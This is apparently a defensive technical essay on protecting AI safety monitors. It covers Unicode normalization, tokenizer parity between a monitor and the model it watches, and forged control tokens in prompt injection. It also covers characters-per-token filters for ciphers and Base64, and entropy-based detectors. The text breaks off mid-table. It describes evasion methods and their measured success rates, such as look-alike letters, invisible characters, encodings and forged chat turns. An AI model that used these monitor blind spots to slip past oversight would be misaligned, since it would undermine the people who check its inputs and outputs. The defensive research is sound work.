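Network security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system is a sensor that copies the packets travelling to an organization's computers and searches them for attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that a packet matters less than how the receiving computer handles it, which the sensor can only predict. Operating systems vary in how they handle malformed packets, and a computer that runs out of memory may drop a packet that the sensor has accepted.

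Ptacek and Newsham called it insertion when the sensor accepts data that the computer rejects, and evasion when the sensor misses data that the computer accepts. They tested four of the most popular commercial systems, and all four were vulnerable to both. In text, similarly, characters that only the monitor receives can keep it from recognizing a word, and characters that only the monitored model receives go unchecked.

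In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) asked which of these failures a better sensor could fix. If the sensor analyses a protocol incompletely, its developers can complete the analysis. But if two computers would treat the same packets differently, better analysis won't show which treatment applies. Likewise, training a monitor on more harmful text won't show whether the monitored model deletes a particular character.

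Their remedy was a traffic normalizer, a device that sits in the path of incoming traffic and rewrites ambiguous packets before they reach either the sensor or the computer. They identified more than 70 such rewrites. The normalizer changes what the computer receives as well as what the sensor receives. A defender who normalizes only the monitor's copy of a message hasn't built the equivalent, because the model still receives the original.

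Changing what the computer receives can disrupt harmless uses of the network. One rewrite raises a counter in each packet to make sure that the packet arrives, but Handley and colleagues point out that this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on the counter. They thought that designers tended to undervalue the uses that such rewrites damage.

Handley and colleagues also considered two alternatives. One is to run a detector on each computer, where it has unambiguous information about how that computer handles each packet, but an organization then has to install and maintain many detectors. The other is for the sensor to follow every possible interpretation separately, which works only when there are few. In their example, four positions that could each hold either of two letters give 16 possible texts, and 20 such positions would give more than a million. Similarly, an AI monitor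 can score two or three fixed versions of a message, but not every combination of possible readings.

Once a normalizer has removed the ambiguity, the sensor and the computer have the same record of which data arrived. The analogy is limited, though, because two language models can receive identical text and still differ in how well they understand it.

### Keeping the raw text and making a normalized copy

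The defender should store each message exactly as it arrived, before any component cleans it. NFKC and look-alike replacement discard information that nobody can restore. Investigators will need the original, and so will any monitor that is supposed to receive the same text as the monitored model.

The next step is to make a normalized copy for one or more monitors. These monitors have to score the copy itself, since a verdict on the raw text is little evidence about what normalization has uncovered. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) gives the general rule that a system should treat decoded or transformed content as untrusted until the system has explicitly reclassified it. Schwarz derived this rule from 41 failure patterns in commercial language models, but had not yet tested the defensive design that applies it.

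The defender then has to decide which version the monitored model receives. NFC is a reasonable choice for ordinary prose, because it merges only encodings that should look and behave alike. It also takes little compute, because much text is already in NFC, as the Unicode Consortium points out, and the software mostly just checks it. Giving NFC text to the model and all its monitors removes one source of mismatch. NFKC, look-alike replacement and the removal of invisible characters do more damage to the text, so they should be applied only to the monitor's copy, except where the set of allowed characters is small, as in a username field.

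Software should assemble the pieces of a prompt before normalizing it, because joining two normalized texts can produce a text that isn't normalized. For example, if one piece ends in the letter a and the next begins with a combining circumflex, NFC combines them into the single character â only after the pieces are joined. Any part of a normalized text is itself normalized, so a monitor that checks a model's output in chunks should receive chunks cut from normalized text, not chunks normalized separately.

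Retrieved documents and model output need the same treatment as user messages. Handley and colleagues warn that normalizing only incoming network traffic leaves the sensor exposed to ambiguous outgoing traffic. Cleaning only user messages would similarly leave an AI monitor exposed to ambiguous text from other sources.

### Logging what changed

For each replacement, the log should record the position, the original code point, the new one and the rule applied. For example, an entry might show that the software replaced U+0430 with U+0061 at position 14 under the look-alike rule. From these entries, an investigator can tell whether a flagged message contained one stray letter from a bad conversion or substituted letters in every sensitive word.

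A change in the text isn't proof of an attack. Handley and colleagues observed that networks carry a good deal of highly unusual but harmless traffic, which causes false alarms when a sensor treats unusual traffic as evasion. Text pasted from PDFs and old databases is similarly unusual but harmless. The log will be more useful if the team first records how many changes of each kind occur in normal traffic in each language.

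The team also has to decide what happens when the cleaning step crashes or a text exceeds the monitor's limit. Ptacek and Newsham call a system fail-open if disabling it removes its protection but leaves everything else running. A monitor should not fail open where a missed message could do serious harm. But if failures block messages, an attacker may be able to cause failures to shut out legitimate users, as Handley and colleagues noted of their normalizer.

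### What Unicode's standards repair

NFC and NFKC each repair a limited set of alterations.

| Alteration | NFC | NFKC | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent encoded as a separate character | repaired | repaired | nothing |
| Full-width or circled letter | unchanged | repaired | a check for lost meaning |
| Cyrillic о in a Latin word | unchanged | unchanged | a look-alike table |
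| Zero-width space inside a word | unchanged | unchanged | a removal rule for each script |

NFKC can remove important meaning. For example, it changes a count of 10⁵ bacteria to 105, so a monitor that judges laboratory instructions from the NFKC copy alone would receive the wrong quantity.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) specifies ways to detect possible security problems, including look-alike letters, and provides a table that maps characters to others they resemble. To compare two strings, software replaces the characters in each according to the table, producing a "skeleton", and checks whether the two skeletons match. A match can reveal that a new username imitates an existing one.

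A skeleton is a poor input for a monitor. According to documentation on MetaCPAN, a catalogue of Perl software, skeletons aren't meant for display, storage or transmission. The table maps m to rn because the two look alike in many fonts, so the skeleton of "modern" is "rnodern". A monitor that received skeletons would have to interpret misspellings even in ordinary English.

Even a smaller table can damage text in other languages. Each letter of the Russian word сор, meaning litter, resembles a Latin letter, so full replacement turns it into "cop". The defender can limit replacement to words that mix alphabets, which leaves normal Russian alone. This misses imitations written entirely in one other script, which the Perl software checks for separately.

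The two standards also conflict on 31 of the roughly 6,565 mappings in the look-alike table, according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One example is ſ, the long s of old printing, which NFKC turns into s and the table turns into f because of its shape. A pipeline that applies the table first would therefore put f in place of s in old texts. Every component that is supposed to produce the same normalized copy has to apply the two standards in the same order.

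### Characters that some languages need

Many cleaning scripts delete all invisible characters and combining marks. This does little harm to most English text but changes or breaks words in other languages. The examples below follow from how Unicode encodes the text.

| Original | What the cleaning removes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persian نامه‌ای, "a letter" | an invisible non-joiner | نامهای, "names of" |
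| Hindi कुल, "total" | the vowel sign for u, a combining mark | कल, "yesterday" or "tomorrow" |
| Sinhala ශ්‍රී, the "Sri" of Sri Lanka | an invisible joiner | ශ්රී, without the proper joined form |
| Emoji of a family of three | two invisible joiners | three separate people |
| Flag of Scotland emoji | invisible tag characters | a plain black flag |

A monitor that receives the wrong Hindi word may miss a threat or flag an innocent sentence, which leaves Hindi speakers less protected than English speakers. The normalized copy should therefore be made with separate rules for each script. These rules can usually remove a zero-width space inside an English word, but they should keep joiners and non-joiners in Persian, Sinhala and emoji sequences.

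The cleaning in DeBERTa-ConPara would make all five of these changes, since it removes combining marks and every character that Unicode classes as an invisible format character. Mady and colleagues tested it only on English and say its effect on other scripts is an open question, so a defender with multilingual traffic shouldn't adopt it unchanged.

### How much normalization helps a monitor

The best evidence here comes from detectors of machine-written text, although their task is a stand-in for recognizing harmful messages. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The organizers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of human-written texts, then measured how much machine-written text it caught under 11 kinds of alteration.

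| Alteration | Average share caught |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 49.2% |
| Paraphrase | 60.6% |
| Synonyms | 61.3% |
| Invisible zero-width spaces | 67.9% |
| Misspelling | 66.8% |

A nearly identical set of detectors averaged about 70% on unaltered text. Look-alike letters hurt detection the most, even though the teams had the code that produced them. Dugan and colleagues concluded that detectors struggle to withstand these letters without some form of text cleaning.

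Cleaning has to be specific to the kind of tampering, as three entries from one team suggest. Their system looked for signs of tampering and cleaned the text if it found any. On text with zero-width spaces, all three scored almost exactly the same as on unaltered text. On text with look-alike letters, the best entry's score fell from 46.7% to 20.8%. Deleting an invisible character is fairly easy, but restoring a letter requires a correct mapping from the look-alike to the original.

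The average for zero-width spaces probably makes detectors look better than they are. One older detector caught 55.7% of unaltered machine-written text and 99.9% of text with added zero-width spaces. It was probably reacting to the characters themselves, as detectors did in Shill and Nandi's experiments.

### Normalizing at inference or in training

Mady and colleagues used the same collection of texts to find out when a developer should normalize. They trained versions of their detector on raw or normalized text, then gave each one raw or normalized text at inference, when the trained model judges new documents. The hidden test had 672,000 items. The table shows the share of machine-written text that each version detected at a 1% false alarm rate.

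| Training text | Text at inference | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| normalized | raw | 79.5% |
| raw | raw | 93.8% |
| normalized | normalized | 94.5% |
| raw | normalized | 96.6% |

Normalizing only the training text gave by far the worst result because it removed many of the training examples. The training collection contained clean texts and altered copies of them. Normalization turned many of the altered copies back into exact duplicates, which the preparation software discarded. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of about 35%. The lost examples included those that would have trained the detector to handle look-alike letters and invisible characters.

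Almost all the benefit came from those two kinds of alteration. When the detector was trained on normalized text and run on raw text, it caught 11.05% of texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of texts with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%, and also normalizing text at inference raised both to 96.98%, the same as on unaltered text. For nine of the other categories, normalizing at inference lowered the detection rate by 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points.

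Mady and colleagues found that normalizing the input also helped Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that has a different tokenizer and needed no training for the task. Its score on text with look-alike letters rose from 0.683 to 0.873, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The smaller gaps in the table are less certain because each row comes from a single training run. When the team trained one configuration from three random starting points, its results on this measure spanned 10.68 points. The worst row differs from the others by more than that, but the best two rows are only two points apart. A defender can therefore rely on normalizing the monitor's input at inference, at least in English. Training on raw text is also sensible because it preserves examples of tampering, but its added benefit is uncertain once that input is normalized.

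The buyer needs to know which Unicode normalization form a monitor uses and whether the vendor applied it to the training text, at inference, or both. A vendor who promises only that the monitor "supports Unicode normalization" hasn't provided these details.

### Testing two tokenizers for parity

A parity test runs the same strings through the monitor's input software and the monitored model's, then compares the results. It requires no harmful text and no verdicts, so a team can repeat the test whenever it updates either component.

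The test strings should include both encodings of accented letters, styled letters, look-alike characters, invisible characters, emoji and the written forms of both models' control tokens. For normalization, the Unicode Consortium publishes test cases that any conforming program must pass. The team also needs ordinary sentences in every language it serves, because a pipeline can handle each special character correctly and still damage ordinary text in a language such as Persian.

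For each string, the test should compare:

- the code points that remain after cleaning
- the text that results from converting the tokens back
- any unknown tokens
- any control tokens that came from the content of a message
- how much of a long text fits within the token limit

Tokenizers with different vocabularies produce different tokens, so the parity test has to check for information that only the monitor or only the monitored model keeps. The most serious failures occur when the monitor loses a character that the monitored model keeps. If both keep the character but represent it differently, the parity test can't show whether the difference affects the monitor's verdicts, so the team has to test those verdicts on altered items.

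Even a single model can tokenize characters that look identical in different ways. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer without normalization may have two tokens for é, one for each way of encoding it. A model with such a tokenizer learned the two tokens separately and might handle one better than the other.

Different Unicode versions can also cause the monitor and the monitored model to read different text. Unicode guarantees that normalization gives the same result in every version since 4.1, but only for characters that both versions define. If the monitor's library is older and doesn't recognize characters that the monitored model's software does, the two may normalize a new script differently. The test report should record the Unicode version of each component.

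A customer can't run the full parity test on a commercial model whose tokenizer is secret. Asking the model to repeat or spell the test strings will show whether it can recover them, but not how its tokenizer processed them. The vendor is better placed to run the test, and a customer can ask for the results.

### Control tokens that text cannot imitate

Normalization does not stop forged control tokens, because their written forms consist of ordinary characters. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) selected, from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public site, the 256 that had a chat template and usable control tokens. In all 256, text inside a user's message could produce a real control token.

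Developers usually recommend a setting called split_special_tokens, which tells the tokenizer to treat control tokens in messages as plain text. It left 56.6% of the tokenizers exposed because it affects only tokens that the model's publisher has labelled special, and many publishers don't label the ones that mark tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The share still exposed ranged from 0% for models from Meta, Google and OpenAI to 84.7% for Qwen models.

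Yang and colleagues' alternative uses two tokenizers instead of one. Most tokenizers check text against a list of control tokens before applying their ordinary vocabulary. The method empties this list in a copy of the tokenizer and uses that copy for all message content. The control tokens still exist and keep their numbers, but Yang and colleagues call them nameless because no text is converted to them.

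The template needs another route to the control tokens. The software fills in the template with placeholders where the messages will go, finds the control tokens that the template itself wrote, and inserts their numbers directly. Everything between them goes through the emptied tokenizer. If E is that tokenizer and C is the set of control tokens, then for every text t:

E(t) ∩ C = ∅

With nameless tokenization, no message can contain a control token, whatever its author writes. This guarantee doesn't depend on anticipating particular strings. Yang and colleagues also tried 16,415 altered versions of the control tokens' written forms. An unprotected tokenizer converted 27.3% of them into control tokens, the recommended setting converted 5.1%, and nameless tokenization converted none.

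The method produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer on every prompt without an attack. Average accuracy on three ordinary tasks was 88.9% with the method and 89.1% with the standard tokenizer.

### Why a guarantee about tokens does not stop every attack

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a model should treat only as data. Yang and colleagues placed the same instruction in the input of five models and varied only the marker in front of it. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction when the system message only described the task.

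| Marker before the instruction | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Text resembling a marker | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

The marker's appearance accounted for 30.4 points of a forged user turn's success, and the real control token for only 7.1. Text that merely looked like a boundary was usually enough. A forged system message became more effective without the real token, because the marker's text and the instruction then sat inside the genuine user's turn.

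Nameless tokenization was much more useful when the system message also told the models to treat the user's message as data. With a standard tokenizer, this instruction reduced the success rate of plain injection to 4.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.0% in Ministral-3-8B, but forged turns still succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. Nameless tokenization cut the success rate of forged turns to 50.0% and 23.3%. It is therefore most useful alongside other defenses, though it added nothing for models already trained to separate instructions from data.

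Yang and colleagues tested models that carry out tasks, not monitors. The design still has an advantage for monitors because it preserves every character of a message, whereas a filter that deletes forged markers also deletes the evidence of the attempted forgery. In a test of 200 items, they asked models to copy, name, count or black out markers in a block of text. Accuracy was 2.2% after deletion, 8.5% with the standard tokenizer and 59.9% with nameless tokenization.

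Another filter in the same study replaced each marker's letters with full-width look-alikes. This could fail if the pipeline later applies NFKC, which turns full-width letters back into ordinary ones. A team that combines normalization with any control-token defense should check the tokens that reach the model.

### One monitor that matches, others that differ

The advice so far, to give the monitor the same input as the monitored model, seems to conflict with using different tokenizers to avoid shared mistakes. A group of monitors can do both, and the best arrangement is probably at least one monitor that matches the model, alongside others that tokenize the message differently.

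| Monitor | What it receives | What it adds | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | the model's own text and tokens | keeps everything the model receives | may understand fragments less well than the model |
| Normalized | the cleaned copy | restores look-alike and styled letters | loses hidden text and some distinctions |
| Different | the original text through another tokenizer | may keep intact a word that the model's tokenizer splits | may delete or fail to recognize characters |

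The case for the matching monitor is that only it is guaranteed to receive everything the model does. A detector on the receiving computer had the same advantage over a network sensor. If every monitor in a group deletes invisible characters, they all have the same gap, however differently they segment text. Dreger, Kreibich and colleagues reached a similar compromise in network security by keeping the network-based detector and using information from the hosts to improve its analysis.

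However, a monitor can share a tokenizer with the model it checks and still interpret text less accurately. Monitors are often smaller than the models they check, to save money. Results from Alibaba's Qwen3 models showed that a larger model can interpret styled text much better than a smaller one with the same tokenizer. A small matching monitor could therefore receive every token of a styled message and still miss meaning that a larger model would pick up. XGLM's result suggests that a monitor with NFKC would do better on many such messages, which is a good reason not to rely on the matching monitor alone.

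If a matching monitor uses the monitored model's standard tokenizer and template, a forged control token in a message could become a real boundary in the monitor's own prompt, and someone could then address the monitor directly. "Matching" should therefore mean that the two models receive the same *content* as data. Both should use nameless tokenization or an equivalent, and the monitor's instructions should be kept separate from the message it is judging.

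The argument also weakens when the monitored model will pass the text to a person or to a program that decodes it, because a matching monitor has no particular advantage in interpreting text meant for them. The normalized copy is closer to what a person sees, and a monitor that reads the program's output would see something closer to the decoded text.

A defender can test whether a matching monitor helps by comparing two groups of monitors, only one of which includes it. The groups should have the same number of monitors and the same overall false alarm rate. The tester gives both groups altered harmful messages that the monitored model still acts on. The better group is the one in which fewer of these messages get past every monitor. If the matching monitor catches nothing that the others miss, the defender can use its place for something else.

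Mady and colleagues tested detectors without a monitored model, and Yang and colleagues tested models without monitors, so neither study made this comparison. Until someone makes it, the case for a matching monitor rests mainly on the network precedent and on the fact that a monitor can't judge characters it never receives.

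## Using token counts to flag unusual input

A tokenizer can also help detect unusual input. A message that has far more tokens than usual for its length probably isn't ordinary prose. Counting tokens takes so little compute that a defender can check every message this way before any monitor runs.

### Characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this idea to filter ciphers and encodings, which can hide a harmful request from a monitor even when the monitored model can decode it. The filter works because BPE builds long tokens only from frequent strings. Most common English words are single tokens, but enciphered words were rare or absent in the tokenizer's training text, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces.

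characters per token = characters in the text / tokens in the text

The paper's example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the plain text into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. Encoding the passage with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, keeps the length the same but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter flags any text with fewer than 2.92 characters per token, so it passes the original and flags the encoded version.

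Each tokenizer needs its own threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan used 2.69 for Qwen 3, 2.71 for Llama 3.2 and 2.81 for Gemma 3. The method doesn't work with a byte-level model such as ByT5, because plain English and its enciphered version would both score exactly 1. The filter can use a different tokenizer from the monitored model's, so a defender can apply it even when the vendor keeps that model's tokenizer secret.

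### How accurate the filter was

Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each one in five ways: a Caesar cipher, Base64 (which represents data with 64 common characters), binary digits, reversed text, and leetspeak (which replaces some letters with digits). Accuracy on the resulting set of about 120,000 items was between 99.7% and 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer.

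About five in every six items were encoded, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored about 83%. Error rates are more informative and can be estimated from the published figures. When Zychlinski and Kainan compared the original prompts with one encoding at a time, the GPT-4o filter scored 99.6% on four of the five encodings. Because these scores were identical, nearly all the errors were probably false alarms on the same original prompts. Originals made up half of each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% means that the filter flagged about 0.8% of them. The same calculation gives 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. Reversed text was slightly harder to detect, and the GPT-4o filter missed roughly 0.4% of it.

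These are good results for such a simple method, but they come from a narrow range of text. All the original prompts were in English, and every encoded prompt was encoded in full. Zychlinski and Kainan also seem to have chosen each threshold on the same prompts they then scored. That is probably a smaller problem, because they had only one number to fit.

### Comparison with perplexity

An older way to find unusual text is to measure its perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts it. For a text of n tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it:

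perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) tested perplexity filters against attack strings produced by an automatic search. The strings looked like gibberish, and the filters caught practically all of them. But the filters also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions when they scored whole prompts, and 8.9% when they scored each prompt in short windows. Jain et al. considered this too many to reject and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses.

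A harmless typo can raise perplexity sharply. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good" and 237 for "This film is bad", but 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Perplexity filters can also miss attacks written in normal language. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones, and warns that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause false alarms.

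Zychlinski and Kainan calculated perplexity with three small models and found no clear separation between original and encoded prompts. Adding characters per token made the separation clear, though they show this in plots and give no accuracy figure for perplexity alone. One likely reason perplexity did not separate the prompts is that encoded text can be quite predictable. A binary message contains only ones, zeros and spaces, so few continuations are possible, but the tokenizer still cuts the message into short pieces.

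Characters per token is also cheaper, because perplexity requires running a language model.

### Chinese, Arabic and a second tokenizer

The filter fails on ordinary text in some languages. *ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026) measured characters per token with GPT-4o's tokenizer on the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table compares the results for nine of the paper's eleven languages with Zychlinski and Kainan's threshold of 2.92.

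| Language | Characters per token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.15 | pass |
| German | 4.32 | pass |
| Russian | 3.81 | pass |
| Hindi | 3.46 | pass |
| Arabic | 2.70 | flag |
| Thai | 2.08 | flag |
| Korean | 1.71 | flag |
| Chinese | 1.23 | flag |
| Japanese | 1.18 | flag |

One short article gives only a rough average, but the Chinese and Japanese scores are far below the threshold. Many Chinese words have only one or two characters, so a token can contain a whole word and still be short. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, which also shortens its words. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary Chinese scores lower than the enciphered English in the King example.

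Zychlinski and Kainan's solution is to add GPT-2's tokenizer, whose training text was almost entirely English. It has no single token for most Chinese characters and splits them into bytes. Decoding one of these fragments by itself still yields at least one character, often a placeholder for invalid bytes. The filter decodes every GPT-2 token separately, adds up the lengths and compares the total with the length of the text:

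GPT-2 ratio = total length of separately decoded tokens / length of the text

For example, GPT-2 splits the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") into six tokens, so the ratio is at least 2. For English text, plain or enciphered, the lengths of the decoded tokens add up to the original length, so the ratio is 1.

| Text | GPT-4o characters per token | GPT-2 ratio | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
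| Plain English | high | 1 | pass |
| Enciphered English | low | 1 | flag |
| Plain Chinese | low | above 1 | do not apply the threshold |

A defender learns more here from both tokenizers than from either alone, because GPT-4o's broad vocabulary and the gaps in GPT-2's are both useful. GPT-4o's tokenizer can't supply the GPT-2 ratio because it has whole tokens for common Chinese characters. GPT-2's tokenizer could supply both measures, but its vocabulary is so heavily English that it would probably split French and German text into short pieces and flag more of it.

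The ratio is only an approximate test of script. GPT-2 has a token for the Cyrillic о, for example, so Russian text could have a ratio close to 1. One emoji can raise the ratio of an otherwise English message above 1, so the defender should test each stretch of text separately rather than exempt the whole message. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test enciphered Chinese or Arabic, so a service with many users in those languages can't rely on this filter to protect them.

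### Code, names and smaller languages

Other researchers have since measured token lengths in text that Zychlinski and Kainan didn't include. These measurements show where false alarms are likely, although they weren't tests of the filter.

Most ordinary code should pass. According to *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), the median across 80 language models was 3.69 bytes per token for Python and 3.36 for C++, compared with 4.17 for English encyclopedia text. Nearly every character in code is one byte, so the code figures are roughly characters per token. However, the lowest average for C++ was 2.72, which is close to the filter's thresholds, and individual files vary around these averages. *CASHEWS* (2026), which describes a tool for finding malicious software packages, notes that "Hello World" takes two tokens while the shorter identifier "_0x50e6" takes six, or about 1.2 characters per token. Passwords,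 tracking numbers and other random-looking strings should also score low.

Unfamiliar names can score low too. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) show in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that the Hawaiian fish name humuhumunukunukuāpua'a takes between 9 and 13 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Qwen's tokenizer splits the name's 22 characters into 11 tokens, an average of 2.0 characters per token, which is below the Qwen 3 threshold of 2.69. One such name would hardly affect the average of a long message, but a short query about the fish might trigger a flag.

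Languages written in the Latin alphabet but rare in tokenizer training text are harder to handle, because the GPT-2 ratio usually can't distinguish them from enciphered English. *The African Language Tax* reports that, with the tokenizer GPT-4o uses, the median African language in its sample needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Most of these languages use the Latin alphabet. If their words were as long as English words, a language at the median would have about 2.7 characters per token, just below the threshold, and languages with longer words would have more.

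The number of tokens a language needs relative to English can also depend heavily on the tokenizer. In *AgentShield* (2026), Kurdish text needed 3.87 times as many tokens as English with an older OpenAI tokenizer and 2.33 times as many with the newer one. Defenders should therefore measure the false alarm rate for each language with the exact tokenizer they use, and measure it again after changing tokenizers.

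### Partly encoded and slightly altered messages

An average over a whole message can hide a short encoded passage. Suppose a message contains 1,000 characters of plain English and 100 enciphered characters, with the same token lengths as in the King example. It would average about 4.3 characters per token and pass easily.

Zychlinski and Kainan therefore also apply the filter to a sliding window, which moves through the message a few tokens at a time. They found that the measure worked on texts as short as about three tokens, and they illustrate the sliding version with a five-token window. They don't report the sliding version's false alarm rate, which is probably higher than the rate for whole prompts because each message has many more chances to trigger a flag. A 500-token message has 496 five-token windows. If each window had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the message would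 have a 39% chance of at least one. The true figure would be lower because overlapping windows aren't independent. However, a five-token window inside the Hawaiian fish name would probably trigger a flag every time.

Slight alterations are harder to detect because they change the count little. Altıntaş and colleagues show that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "doctro" into two tokens, only one more than "doctor". One such error in the King passage would lower its average from 4.79 to 4.75, and the passage would need 82 extra tokens to fall below the threshold. The type of alteration also matters, since typing errors in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced two to three times as many new tokens as filler did at the same rate.

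A message with look-alike letters throughout would probably trigger the filter, since Mady and colleagues found that such letters more than tripled token counts. But Wang and colleagues found that altering the words that make a message harmful does the most damage to a monitor. A few altered words may barely change the average, so the defender needs the code-point checks and normalized copy from the previous section to find them.

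*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) uses separate components to detect hidden messages in a model's output. One analyzes statistics from two language models, including the differences between their scores. Another scans for suspicious invisible characters and triggers cleaning whenever it finds one, regardless of the first component's score. The scanner can respond to a single inserted character, but it would need exceptions for languages and emoji that normally use such characters.

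### Looking for a lasting change

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents a detector for attack strings that an automatic search appends to a request. Newer search methods make these strings more fluent, which weakens perplexity filters. A filter based on characters per token would probably miss many of them too, because fluent text consists largely of ordinary words.

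Their detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It takes the typical entropy of the fixed system prompt as a baseline and measures how far each token of the user's message deviates from it. It then adds these deviations Z to a running total W that can't fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

A single surprising word raises the total only briefly, while a lasting shift in uncertainty pushes it over the threshold. The point where the total last left zero also indicates where the suspicious passage begins.

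Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested six models on 1,012 prompts with attack strings and 1,012 harmless prompts selected to have similar perplexity. As intended, whole-prompt perplexity did about as well as guessing, scoring 0.46 to 0.51. The running total scored 0.82 to 0.91, and the best windowed perplexity filter for each model scored 0.77 to 0.91.

Most of the improvement came from accumulating evidence rather than from using entropy. In a comparison on one model, a running total of each token's improbability, the quantity behind perplexity, did better than the entropy version. A running total of token lengths might also work better than a fixed window, but neither research team tested one.

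### How often a flag is right

How far a defender can trust a flag depends on how rare manipulated messages are. Let b be the share of inputs that somebody has manipulated, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is:

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is manipulated, and that the detector catches 99% of manipulated inputs and flags 1% of the rest. In a million inputs, the detector catches 99 of the 100 manipulated ones and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags are correct, or about one in a hundred.

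| Share of inputs manipulated | Correct flags per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 6 | 825,000 | 1,667 | 99.8% |
| 4.2% | 41,580 | 9,580 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The first row uses the mix in Zychlinski and Kainan's dataset, where nearly every flag would be right. The second matches a simulated message stream used by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, who chose 4.2% because earlier work had found that 3% to 10% of logged inputs were toxic or unsafe. Those figures cover every kind of unsafe input, and most unsafe requests may be in plain language, so the share of encoded inputs could be far smaller. Each service has to estimate its own share.

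If 1 input in 10,000 were manipulated, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01% for half its flags to be right. The estimated rates for the characters-per-token filter, 0.4% to 1.2%, are at least 40 times as high.

### What a flag can justify

A flag can justify a closer look. In the example, the detector flags about 1% of messages, so a defender could send these to a slower and more capable monitor. If that monitor had a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate on the flagged messages, it would keep 89 of the 99 correct flags and 200 of the 9,999 false ones. Human reviewers would then have 289 flags to check instead of 10,098, and about 31% of them would be right.

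That calculation is optimistic, because a monitor may not understand the flagged text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that look for harmful intent in a model's internal activity. The probes scored about 0.60, little better than guessing, on enciphered text that the underlying model couldn't interpret. The second reading should therefore include an attempt to decode the text. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that decodes Base64 passages and marks them as decoded before a classifier judges them. The defender may need a stronger model or a person to decode an unknown cipher.

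A flag can't justify blocking the message or treating its sender as an attacker. Encoded text is often harmless. In *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), for example, one user asks a model to decode a Base64 message that turns out to be "Hello World", another asks why web addresses represent a space as %20, and a third asks about order A7B3D. Automatic blocking would also most affect people who write in languages the tokenizer handles badly. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false alarms by language and subject and using their detector alongside a monitor that judges meaning.

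The absence of a flag also doesn't justify skipping the monitor. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to decide which messages to send to Llama Guard. This cut calls to one version by 42% and to another by 34%, without worsening a score that combines misses and false alarms. But all the harmful prompts in that test contained the kind of attack string that their detector is designed to catch. A harmful request in plain English has a normal number of characters per token, so a defender who used the characters-per-token filter in the same way would let it through without the monitor checking it.

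## Training a monitor to tolerate changes in tokenization

A count of tokens can miss a message with only a few altered words, so the monitor still has to recognize words that the tokenizer splits in unfamiliar ways. Normalization restores some of these words. For the rest, a developer can train the monitor to reach the same verdict however a word is split. This training doesn't make the monitor more expensive to run, so it is worth trying before paying for a second monitor.

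### One text, many token sequences

There are up to eight ways to split a four-letter word into tokens, because each of the three gaps between its letters may or may not be a token boundary. A 20-letter string has up to 2¹⁹ splits, or more than half a million. In training, a model normally receives only one of these, the canonical tokenization, so one might expect it to be unable to understand the others.

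Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models perform surprisingly well on retokenized text. They tested three instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) on retokenized versions of 20 English benchmarks. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
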